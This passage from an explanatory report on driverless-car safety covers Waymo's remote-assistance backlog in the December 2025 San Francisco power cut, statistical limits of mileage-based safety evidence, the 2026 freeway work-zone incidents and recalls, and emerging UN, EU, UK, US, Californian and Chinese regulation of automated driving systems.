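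The company could keep 83 assistants on duty, but on an ordinary day they would be idle about 90 per cent of the time. It could also bring in extra staff at short notice, but this only helps if they arrive before the queue has blocked the streets. Other options are to program the cars to request help less often, or to ensure that waiting cars can park out of the way.

### The San Francisco power cut

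On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Traffic signals went dark, and many of Waymo's robotaxis stopped in the road. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a remote assistant a request to confirm their choice. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests spiked, a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion.

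Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, testified that the cars coped early in the outage but made more and more requests as it continued into the evening, according to The Voice of San Francisco. City officials cited company data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage*).

The surge also delayed answers on Waymo's hotline for emergency crews, according to the county transportation authority, SFCTA. The same surge could therefore leave a robotaxi in a fire crew's way and delay the answer to the crew's call. The city's transport agency, SFMTA, told the state regulator of three events in which driverless cars had directly affected the fire department's response.

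Waymo attributed the delays to the number of requests, but the loss of mobile phone networks was another possible common cause. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out these networks, and a car that loses its connection cannot reach an assistant. Stanford CIS, the university's centre for internet and society, also observed that some robotaxis were blocking others. An assistant who deals with each car separately may not be able to clear such a jam, because the cars have to move in the right order.

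Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The staffing problem supports his view. The driving system could handle most dark signals and assistants could answer occasional questions, but the company had not ensured that the available staff could keep up with the number of questions in a large outage.

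Waymo paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves. It said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in the service's operation and had found them effective in smaller outages. It is now sending its cars information about power cuts so they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce the backlog, but it removes some human checks. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how often an assistant's answer prevented a mistake, which Waymo could check in its own records.

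The California Public Utilities Commission, which oversees robotaxi passenger services in the state, took up the outage in proceedings it had already opened to write new rules. In January 2026 its administrative law judge sent written questions about safety and reliability, which Waymo (2026) answered in a filing. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) described the company as "tight-lipped" at a public conference that month. At a city hearing in March, Waymo apologised and agreed with officials that it relied too much on emergency crews to move disabled cars. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators need to control how companies use remote assistance.

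### Does the supervisor mainly absorb the blame?

Critics argue that a human supervisor may add little safety and mainly give the company someone to blame. On this view, the company makes a person responsible for a system that nobody could watch effectively or correct in time. After an accident, the supervisor is on record as having been in charge, so the company has less reason to fix the design.

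The Tempe crash gives this objection some support. The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision only as contributing factors. But most of its findings concern the company, and the agency does not assign legal blame.

Defenders of human supervision reply that it can work if the company designs the job properly. The supervisor needs a manageable workload, as well as the information, time and authority that any layer needs. The takeover studies support alerts that use sound or vibration. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand briefly in every shift, or having them practise in a simulator. She warned against making the real system fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

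The company also has to test the arrangement under the conditions that will require it. It could hold unannounced drills, measuring the slowest responses as well as the average, and replay a citywide outage with only the usual night staff on duty. Timing a single request on a quiet afternoon would be poor evidence of how supervisors would cope on a day like 20 December, just as Boeing's tests without the extra alarms were poor evidence of how pilots would cope with a failed sensor. A law that requires human oversight, such as Article 14 of the EU AI Act, cannot ensure that a supervisor is effective without this kind of evidence.

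Some failures develop within a few seconds and without warning, too fast for any supervisor to respond. For these, Bainbridge called for a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process.

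## Unforeseen hazards and monitoring after deployment

Engineers can build automatic responses and train operators only for dangers they know about. An unforeseen hazard is a source of harm that the designers did not identify before deployment. In-service monitoring, the collection and analysis of safety data once a system is in use, is the layer meant to find these hazards before they hurt anyone. It also has to catch known hazards that the company wrongly believed it had fixed, as happened with Waymo's robotaxis on freeways in 2026.

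### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard for harm that arises when nothing has broken, divides situations by whether the developers know about them and whether the system handles them safely. For a robotaxi, the four groups might include:

| | The car handles it safely | The car does not |
|---|---|---|
| Developers know about it | A lane closed by upright cones in daylight | Thick fog, so the company keeps its cars in the depot |
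| Developers do not know about it | A carnival parade that nobody planned for, where the car simply stops | A slanting line of cones that the software takes for stray objects |

Developers try to reduce both known and unknown dangers. Testing reveals unknown dangers, and developers then improve the system or restrict where the car can drive. A software update can undo this work. If retraining makes the car worse at recognising upright cones and nobody repeats the old tests, a situation that used to be safe becomes dangerous without anyone knowing.

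The standard calls for developers to argue that few unknown dangers remain. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, object that it gives no guidance on how few is few enough, and they expect some to remain in any complex system. Developers can easily predict that poor lighting will affect a camera, but they are much less likely to predict a combination of conditions, such as a wet road reflecting warning lights while a truck hides a sign. Burton and McDermid add that a system cannot detect its own uncertainty about something its model of the world leaves out, so the remedy has to come from outside the system.

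Some surprising accidents involve hazards that were at least partly foreseen. The hazard in the Cruise accident, in which another car threw a pedestrian into a robotaxi's path and the robotaxi then dragged her, was probably close to unforeseen. Before San Francisco's power cut, however, Waymo had planned for dark traffic signals but not for so many requests for help at once. In other cases, a company knows about a hazard and tries to fix it, but wrongly believes the fix worked.

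A company needs different kinds of monitoring for unforeseen, rare and repaired hazards. To find a hazard nobody imagined, it has to look widely and listen to outsiders. If it knows about a hazard but considers it rare, it should count how often the hazard occurs. After a repair, it should look for recurrences and treat even one as a reason to doubt the repair.

### What miles without an accident can prove

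Suppose harmful events happen at random, at a steady rate of *r* per mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without one is e^(−*rn*). If *r* were as high as 3/*n*, that chance would be e^(−3), or about 5 per cent. This gives the "rule of three" for a record with no events:

95% upper bound on the rate ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If a fleet drives 1 million miles without entering a closed lane, its operator can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that such entries happen less than once every 333,000 miles. If the fleet then expands to 3 million miles a week, that record is consistent with a rate of up to nine entries a week.

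Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a US research organisation, applied this reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars had no higher a death rate, a company would need about 275 million miles without a death, since 3 ÷ 275 million is about 1.09 per 100 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If there were a single death, the company would need about 435 million miles. Estimating the actual death rate to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles.

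Large fleets can now cover 275 million miles fairly quickly, but the calculation holds only if the system and its surroundings stay the same. For example, 4,000 cars that each drive 40,000 miles a year cover 160 million miles in total. If the company releases new software every month, each version drives only about 13 million miles. Even if no one dies over that distance, the company can only rule out death rates more than about 20 times the human rate.

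Discarding all the miles that older versions drove would be too strict. A new layout for the passenger's screen should not affect the brakes, and engineers can replay old recordings to see whether a new driving system responds differently. But retraining a learned component can change its behaviour in situations where nobody intended a change. The company has to justify any older miles it counts, and its reasons may be wrong.

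The evidence is even weaker when a car moves to new roads. Millions of miles on city streets show that it can handle junctions and cyclists, but provide little evidence of how it responds at freeway speed to a lane that closes overnight.

### Estimating how many hazards remain undiscovered

A company cannot count the hazards it has not found, but it can estimate how often it will meet a new one. Alan Turing and his fellow codebreaker I. J. Good developed a method for this, which Good published in 1953. If a log contains *N* incidents, and *N*₁ of them belong to types that appear only once, then:

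chance that the next incident is of a new type ≈ *N*₁ ÷ *N*

Suppose a robotaxi company has logged 1,000 incidents, and 40 are of types it has seen only once. The chance that the next incident is of a new type is about 40 ÷ 1,000, or 4 per cent. This is because an incident picked at random from the log has a 4 per cent chance of being one of the 40, which match no other incident in the log. The next incident is much like one picked at random, so it has about the same chance of matching none of the others.

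An estimate of 4 per cent means the company should expect about one new type of incident in its next 25. If the estimate falls to 1 per cent after another year, the company has probably seen most of the common types. A sudden rise after an update would suggest that the new software fails in new ways.

The estimated chance of a new type of incident depends on how finely the company sorts its incidents. "Entered a closed lane" is one type, but an engineer might split it into ramps with closure signs, gaps between cones and police roadblocks, and so get a higher figure. The estimate is also reliable only if the next incidents come from the same conditions as the old ones, which stops being true when a company opens a freeway service. Nor does it measure how dangerous a new type would be. Even if a log contains many scraped bumpers and no injuries, the next new type of incident could kill a road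 worker.

### The monitoring loop

UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products, connects monitoring to the safety case by calling for safety performance indicators, measurements with thresholds that test particular claims in the case. A company might claim that its cars enter closed freeway lanes less than once in 10 million freeway miles. The indicator would then be the number of entries per freeway mile. If it exceeds the threshold, the claim is false, and the company can no longer rely on it in the safety case, even if nobody has been hurt.

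A company can build a monitoring loop around these indicators:

1. It measures the indicators and collects near misses from vehicle logs, remote operators, passengers, police and road crews.
2. It triages the reports by how badly someone could have been hurt, how often the problem occurs and how many vehicles share its cause.
3. If the danger is serious, it restricts the service at once, for example by keeping cars off freeways.
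4. It finds the cause and repairs it.
5. It checks that the repair worked before lifting the restriction, and keeps checking afterwards.

Near misses are hard to collect because a car that misclassifies cones as stray objects would not log that it had entered a closed lane. The run-time detectors for unfamiliar scenes may miss the error too. The company therefore needs a source of data that does not depend on the car's own classifications. It could, for instance, compare each car's route every morning with the highway agency's record of lane closures.

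The rule of three also gives the mileage needed for the final check. If a fleet used to enter a closed lane once per million freeway miles, it needs 3 million miles without an entry to show that the rate has fallen at all, and 30 million to show that it has fallen tenfold. Simulations and track tests can provide evidence sooner, but only for the versions of the problem that engineers think to test.

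NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus with flashing red lights, then drove on before the lights went off. In Austin, the school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a student was crossing the street. Waymo said it had updated every affected car by November 2025, but most of the violations happened after that, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had been adequate.

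Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is encouraging but limited evidence, because somebody must see and report a violation before a citation is issued, and schools close for much of the summer.

### Waymo's cars in freeway work zones

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo wrote and submitted, provides much of the public record of what went wrong in spring 2026.

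The first known entry of a Waymo car into a work zone was in Phoenix on 11 April 2026, and five more followed there on 19 April. Each time, the car drove past signs closing a ramp and into a construction zone that the road authorities had planned. Two preventive layers failed. Waymo had not routed its cars around the works, and the driving system did not recognise the signs. Monitoring worked, though perhaps slowly. An internal committee began reviewing the events on 20 April, nine days after the first entry and one day after the other five. It restricted freeway driving until Waymo had made its cars better at recognising and responding to closures.

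On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones separating an open freeway lane from lanes under construction. Waymo said the driving system had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. In the second case, better recognition of closures would not be enough, because a car could detect the works and still drive into them. The seven incidents in one day also show how cars running the same software can share a failure.

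Waymo's cars entered closed lanes despite any run-time monitor they may have had to prevent it. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Elliot Slade, a passenger whose Waymo drove through a construction zone that month, recalled construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and said the car sped up. Police chased it before it left the highway.

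Restriction, a later layer, worked quickly this time. Waymo's committee met on 19 May and again restricted freeway driving until the company could find and address the causes. Waymo paused freeway rides in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami.

On 8 June, Waymo's safety board decided on a recall. It covered 3,871 vehicles, every one that could use freeways without a driver. Nobody had to bring a car to a garage, because Waymo owned them all and the remedy was new software. The repair strengthened several layers:

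- The driving system became better at recognising construction zones and gave them more priority over other hazards.
- A car that detected it might be in a construction zone would slow down and respond better to emergency vehicles.
- Waymo improved how it identified planned works and kept cars out of them.
- Remote assistants could do more to help a car that had entered one.

This was a sensible design, since a car that missed the cones might still slow down. But in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, safety researcher Philip Koopman was sceptical of Waymo's record with fast repairs. He asked why the company had not treated its quick fixes as recalls from the start, and whether it was at least reporting them to NHTSA. A quick fix can protect people sooner than a formal recall, and a company can do both. A recall lets outsiders learn what the company changed and look for recurrences.

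According to the recall report, freeway operations began to resume on 25 June, and all the affected cars had the new software by 29 June. Press accounts put the return about a month later. Holt (2026), in *Waymos Are Starting To Run On Freeways Again*, reported it on 29 July, and Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, expected cars on Bay Area freeways within days. The company may have begun with trips without passengers, which would explain the difference. In September it extended freeway service to Austin.

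The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo cars were involved in eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked its way. The repair had therefore failed in at least some situations, and Waymo did not restrict the service in time to prevent these incidents.

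On 6 November, Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars could use freeways, to keep them away from closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars drove into roadworks marked with cones. Waymo added further limits on 10 and 11 November, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese newspaper report on the company's filing. The failure of the first limit is arguably more worrying than the failure of the software. A company relies on a restriction while it does not yet understand a problem, so the restriction has to cover more than the known cases. Keeping the cars off all freeways would have done that.

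California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which can restrict a company's permit, barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It described the cars as an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones. Associated Press (2026) reported that Waymo had also temporarily restricted freeway operations in its other markets. The regulator provided a further layer of safety after the company's own had failed, but only after repeated incidents. Before its driverless cars can return to the freeways, Waymo must show that they can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. It has continued to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

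Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. One concerns closed freeway lanes and applies to 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. As an interim remedy, the cars are staying off freeways, and at the end of November Waymo was still working on a permanent fix. The other recall followed a collision in May. A car stopped at a junction on a police officer's signal, but passing traffic then hid the officer, and the car moved off without permission. Waymo finished repairing that fault on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

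This resembles the school bus problem, in which cars also stopped correctly and then set off too soon. The causes may differ, but the resemblance is a reason to test a fix on related situations as well as the one that prompted it.

Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?* reports Koopman's suggested explanation for the freeway failures. He thinks Waymo has struggled with subtle details, such as a gap between two cones, since it switched from rules written by engineers to a driving system that learns from examples. Such a system can go wrong when something familiar appears in an unusual setting. Koopman is an outsider, but his explanation fits Waymo's account of cars that drove between cones.

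### Waymo's crash record

While California was calling Waymo's freeway driving an imminent hazard, the company could point to a very good crash record. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban*, gives the company's figures. Over more than 270 million driverless miles to June 2026, Waymo says its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse. The comparison takes this form:

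reduction = 1 − (Waymo's crashes per mile ÷ human drivers' crashes per mile)

If human drivers had 4 injury crashes per million miles, for example, they would have 1,080 in 270 million miles. An 82 per cent reduction would mean about 194 for Waymo over the same distance. With numbers that large, chance is unlikely to explain much of the difference.

This record and California's finding can both be right. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the autumn's closed-lane incidents, so they don't add to the crash count. The figures also stop in June, and most of the miles were driven before the company opened freeways to passengers. Even a complete record could hide a danger confined to a few places. For example, a fleet could have an injury crash rate 82 per cent below the human rate everywhere except near freeway works, where its rate is ten times the human one. If those works made up 1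 in every 1,000 miles driven, the fleet's overall rate would still be 81 per cent below the human rate.

The lack of injuries does not show that entering a work zone is safe. Waymo counted 11 incidents between 1 October and 9 November. If each entry has a chance *p* of injuring someone, the chance of 11 entries without an injury is (1 − *p*)¹¹, which is about 5 per cent when *p* is 0.24. The record is therefore consistent with an injury in almost one entry in four. The true rate is probably much lower, but 11 entries are too few to establish that, especially as several cars entered the same closure.

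Independent research supports Waymo's claim about ordinary streets. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compares Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough to report to police was 68 per cent lower. Its cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often and were rear-ended 40 per cent less often. The 68 per cent figure differs from Waymo's 82 per cent partly because it covers a different kind of crash and an earlier period.

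The main difficulty was finding comparable crashes. Robotaxi companies had to report minor contacts that a human driver would ignore, whereas people fail to report more than half of their crashes to police. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated vehicles and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one if the car had no expensive sensors or company name. They judged only 22 per cent to be reportable or possibly reportable. This method is subjective, although at least two of the three researchers had to agree on each case or settle it in discussion. The study also relied on mileage figures that Waymo publishes voluntarily, and it excluded freeways because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them in those years.

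Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so data from older miles may reflect a different system. Fleet growth can also make Waymo's safety record look worse than it is. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reported that accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added vehicles, but the crash rate per million miles was falling.

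Waymo's record is still short for judging deaths. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about three deaths in 270 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of showing that Waymo was no worse. That rate covers all American roads, and the rate on city streets may be different.

A fair test on freeways would compare how often Waymo's cars and human drivers enter closed lanes. People do it too, sometimes while drunk or looking at a phone. Police crash reports leave out drivers who enter a closed lane and leave it without hitting anything, so researchers would need another source, such as cameras in work zones.

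## What regulators require of driverless vehicles

In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, where the company had already carried passengers for a year. Regulators can also act earlier, by setting requirements that a company must meet before it gets permission to operate and while its cars are running. Two UN regulations from June 2026 cover all these stages, and several governments are building on them.

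### Two UN regulations and the countries they bind

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26. Both cover driving systems from Level 3 upwards, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). They set parallel requirements under different treaties, which determine whom each one binds.

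*First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the Canadian law firm Bennett Jones, explains how Regulation 185 and GTR 26 differ. Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. They approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals, so a car approved in Japan could be sold in the EU without a second approval. GTR 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes Canada, China and the United States, none of which belongs to the 1958 agreement. For these three countries, GTR 26 is a shared template with no legal force until each writes it into its own rules.

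Members of the 1958 agreement can also opt out of Regulation 185. It will not enter into force for a country that objects to it or says it does not intend to apply it from the start (United Nations, 2026).

Published accounts give different dates for when the rules take effect, because the two treaties have different procedures. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the framework was expected to be in force in roughly a month. That cannot be right for Regulation 185, because treaty members have six months from the UN's notification on 30 July 2026 to object. If no more than one-fifth object, the regulation takes effect around 30 January 2027.

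| | UN Regulation No. 185 | GTR No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 agreement | 1998 agreement |
| Some of the members | EU, Japan, South Korea | Canada, China, United States |
| Legal effect | Binds every member that has not opted out | Binds nobody until a country adopts its own rule |
| Entry into force | About 30 January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of members object | Expected about a month after formal notification, in the second half of 2026 |

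### Before a company gets permission

At this stage, regulators check the preventive layers, meaning how well the company has designed and tested the car. Under the UN rules, a manufacturer must submit a safety case showing that its driving system poses no unreasonable risk. The evidence must come from tests in simulation, on closed tracks and on real roads, and must cover the whole operational design domain.

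A car that passes 10,000 simulated lane closures may still miss a dirty cone on a real road if every simulated cone was clean and upright. UN News reports that simulators and other test environments must meet strict credibility criteria. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* mentions confirmatory testing, in which an assessor could, for example, lay out a slanting line of cones that the manufacturer had not chosen.

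The manufacturer must also have an audited safety management system, and Bennett Jones notes that the duties extend to its suppliers and software developers. The audit checks whether the company maintains its other safety layers. It could detect the kind of drift Rasmussen described, but only if the auditor compares decisions across departments.

The driving system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". The law firm Sidley points out in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft GTR does not set a single performance figure. Draft guidance on the GlobalAutoRegs site describes this driver as a general concept. Manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply it, taking account of national differences, and the guidance does not presume that any approach is better than another.

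That choice can decide whether a car passes. Suppose one manufacturer assumes that a competent driver reacts in 0.75 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, while another assumes 1.5 seconds and 6 metres per second squared. At 30 metres per second, the two imaginary drivers need different distances to stop:

- Faster driver: 30 × 0.75 + 30² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 87 metres
- Slower driver: 30 × 1.5 + 30² ÷ (2 × 6) = 120 metres

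A driving system that needs 100 metres is worse than the faster driver but better than the slower one, so an assessor has to examine the imaginary driver as closely as the car.

The UN rules assume that the software does not learn while it is driving. Cars may collect recordings that engineers use for retraining, but a UN discussion paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs treats the retrained software as a new version. The manufacturer has to validate it and have it assessed again before sending it to cars through a controlled update. If cars learned while driving, each could gradually come to behave differently, and the safety case would no longer describe the software in any of them.

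The rule does not make fixed software easier to understand. Some companies now use "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from reading the sensors to choosing the manoeuvre. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan told the UN's working group in October 2026 that such systems can respond flexibly and depend less on detailed maps, but that investigators may struggle to reproduce a failure or find its cause. If such a car drove into a closed lane, its makers might not be able to tell whether it had missed the cones or recognised them and gone ahead. Japan proposed identifying the issues before deciding whether these systems need their own requirements.

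According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to offer a commercial service. Each phase must cover at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles or 500,000 miles for heavy ones. The company also needs a safety case covering its hardware, software and operations.

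These distances are too short to show that a vehicle is safe. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash shows with 95 per cent confidence only that crashes happen less than once every 17,000 miles or so. A person who drove 12,000 miles a year and crashed that often would crash about every 17 months. For heavy vehicles, the same calculation gives a limit of one crash in about 167,000 miles. The minimum distance can keep out a company whose system is plainly not ready, but the safety case has to supply most of the evidence about rare and serious accidents.

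### While the cars are running

The UN rules require a safe fallback if the driving system cannot continue, as a layer for limiting harm. The EU's existing Regulation 2022/1426 applies the same principle at the edge of the operational design domain. France's transport directorate, DGITM (2022), explains that the car must anticipate when rain, fog, darkness or missing lane markings will take it outside that domain. When it reaches the limit, it must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre and inform the operator, if there is one.

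China is more specific about where the car should stop. Under its new standard, if the driver of a Level 3 car fails to take over, the car must be able to change lanes and must aim to stop at the roadside without blocking traffic. It may stop in its own lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. A looser definition might allow a car to stop in a fast lane beside an empty shoulder, which this rule addresses. But changing lanes requires working sensors, so the manufacturer has to make sure enough of them keep running after a failure.

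A Level 3 car also relies on the person in the driving seat as a safety layer. In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed changes to the UN rules on handing control to that person. They think the text does not clearly define when a handover started by the system begins. They want the car to suspend any film when the handover starts, reduce its own control gradually as the person takes over, and resume full control if that person is not driving safely. If the person is still not ready when time runs out, they want the car to move to a mitigated risk condition.

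They would also replace a requirement for contact with the steering wheel, which someone who is asleep can still meet. The person would instead have to be in a position to use the controls and have responded appropriately to the handover.

The UN rules are less developed for remote support. GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that Regulation 185 refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only remote termination, a command that disables the driving system. In October the UK suggested distinguishing remote termination from monitoring a fleet, advising a car that continues to drive itself, and driving a car remotely. It also raised the possibility of new requirements for how a car should perform when expected remote support does not arrive.

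California has standards for remote drivers and assistants, including qualifications and training. In the EU, where remote operators may not drive the car, French guidance from DGITM (2024) adds a supervisor who checks that these operators follow the procedures. These rules help ensure that an assistant recognises a problem and has the authority to act, but not that an assistant is available when 83 requests arrive every minute. A regulator therefore also needs to examine staffing on the worst day the company can reasonably expect.

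California requires a driverless-vehicle company to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, give them access to a manual override and update its plan for working with them every year. A separate team for emergency calls would help the company meet the 30-second limit during a surge of requests from its cars, like the one in San Francisco's power cut.

Local emergency officials can also declare a zone that driverless cars must leave and stay out of. The California DMV says companies must "direct their fleets to leave the identified areas within two minutes" of receiving the officials' message. The two minutes could be the deadline for sending the order or for emptying the zone. A car travelling at 30 kilometres an hour covers 1 kilometre in two minutes, enough to clear a few city blocks if the streets are open. In a traffic jam, a company might send the order on time but its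 cars might be unable to leave.

### After something goes wrong

Investigators need a record of what the car detected and did. The UN rules require each vehicle to carry a data storage system. A May 2026 amendment to the draft GTR, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), set camera images to be recorded from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after it. In the Tempe crash, the software first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, so a recording of that length would have covered the whole period from first detection to impact.

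Manufacturers must also report to the regulator, which supports the monitoring layer. Bennett Jones lists the events that count as reportable:

- collisions
- driving outside the operational design domain
- emergency manoeuvres
- cybersecurity incidents
- unauthorised modifications

Critical events must be reported promptly, with a follow-up report within 30 days where the rules require one. Manufacturers must also submit safety data every year.

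Waymo's freeway incidents show why the prompt report matters more than the follow-up. The first known time a Waymo car entered a work zone was on 11 April 2026. If the UN rules had applied, the 30-day follow-up would have been due on 11 May, after five more cars had entered work zones. A prompt report would have given the regulator up to eight days to act before those five entries.

But a car that drives smoothly between two cones into a closed lane may not trigger a report, because it has not hit anything or braked hard. The entry would be reportable if closed lanes were outside the car's operational design domain, but the company would know about it only if the car detected the closure or someone else told the company.

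The UK considers the UN rules' definition of a "critical occurrence" logically inconsistent. The European Commission wants to sort events by measurable criteria, including delta-V, the change in a vehicle's speed during an impact. It also wants companies to track leading indicators, which measure risky behaviour before a crash happens.

The Commission presented a test of two such indicators on a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Judged by distance to the vehicle ahead, a randomly chosen crash looked riskier than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving 88.3 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. For time to collision, the figure was 83.2 per cent. Both indicators are better suited to detecting the risk of a rear-end crash than the risk of entering a closed lane, because a car can keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead while following it into roadworks.

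California requires reports on system failures, hard braking and immobilised cars, as well as collisions. Companies must also report their mileage, so the regulator can calculate rates. A police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can send the company a notice of noncompliance. These notices give the monitoring layer information that does not depend on the car's own software.

A regulator that finds a serious problem then has to limit the danger. California's department can restrict a company's fleet size, the speed of its cars, and where and in what weather they operate. A regulator that can only shut down the whole service may hesitate until the evidence is overwhelming, whereas one that can impose a narrower limit can do so while it is still investigating. But the limit has to be wide enough. Waymo's first self-imposed restriction, in November, was too narrow to prevent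 its cars from entering closed lanes three more times.

### How national rules differ

| | Main check before service | Notable power or duty afterwards | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Regulation 2022/1426 | An authority approves the type of vehicle | Remote staff may assist the car but not drive it | In force, amended in March 2026 |
| UK, Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The government authorises the vehicle and licenses the company | Ministers can suspend an authorisation on suspicion | Passed, with full implementation planned for 2027 |
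| US federal rules | The manufacturer certifies its own vehicles | Crash reports and recalls | In use, with crash reporting under revision |
| California | Staged permits, test miles and a safety case | Targeted restrictions on the fleet | Adopted in April 2026, with some parts taking effect later |
| China, GB 44721-2026 | The manufacturer must meet a mandatory standard | The standard sets out where a failing car should stop | Applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 |

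The EU's March 2026 amendment added technical specifications for automated valet parking, in which the car parks itself, according to the European Commission (2026). Bennett Jones expects the EU to add Regulation 185 to its approval system, which would make compliance a condition of selling vehicles at Level 3 or above.

The UK arguably has the widest powers on paper, because its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers both the vehicle and the company that runs it. Ministers cannot use the Act's provisions to stop a dangerous service until they are in force. In June 2025 the Department for Transport said it planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, with small passenger pilots from spring 2026.

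In the United States, the federal government learns about problems through mandatory crash reports and corrects them mainly through recalls. A recall works well when new software can fix the defect, which was the aim of Waymo's recalls. It is less suited to a company that has too few remote assistants, because the car itself may have no defect.

In March 2026 NHTSA (2026) asked for a three-year extension of its crash-reporting programme, with changes that reduce the burden on companies and focus on safety-critical information. NHTSA later requested a "reinstatement" instead, which suggests that the earlier approval had expired. The agency is also preparing voluntary guidance on safety cases, work zones and remote assistance, and public comment is open until the end of July 2027.

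China published its final standard for automated driving systems on 30 July 2026, replacing a recommended version from 2024, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*. It becomes mandatory for new vehicle types on 1 July 2027 and for all types a year later. Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that manufacturers must maintain safety throughout the product's life and carry out simulation, field and road tests. The standard also covers remote assistance. Separate guidance on end-to-end systems was still open for comment in November, and Newly Possible's *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* notes that it would not be mandatory.

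### When the whole fleet fails

Most of these rules apply to one car or one event at a time. In a citywide power cut, each stranded robotaxi might have reached a permitted mitigated risk condition, with its hazard lights on and nobody hurt. A company could therefore comply with the fallback rule for every car, even if a thousand of them stopped in one evening and blocked the fire department.

On 2 October 2026 the European Commission proposed that the UN rules require an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures. It also proposed dividing responsibilities between the manufacturer and the company that runs the service. A manufacturer that sells cars to a taxi company, for example, does not decide how many assistants are on duty at night. The proposal is one of many candidates for a second phase of UN work, planned for 2026 to 2028, so it will not bind anyone soon.

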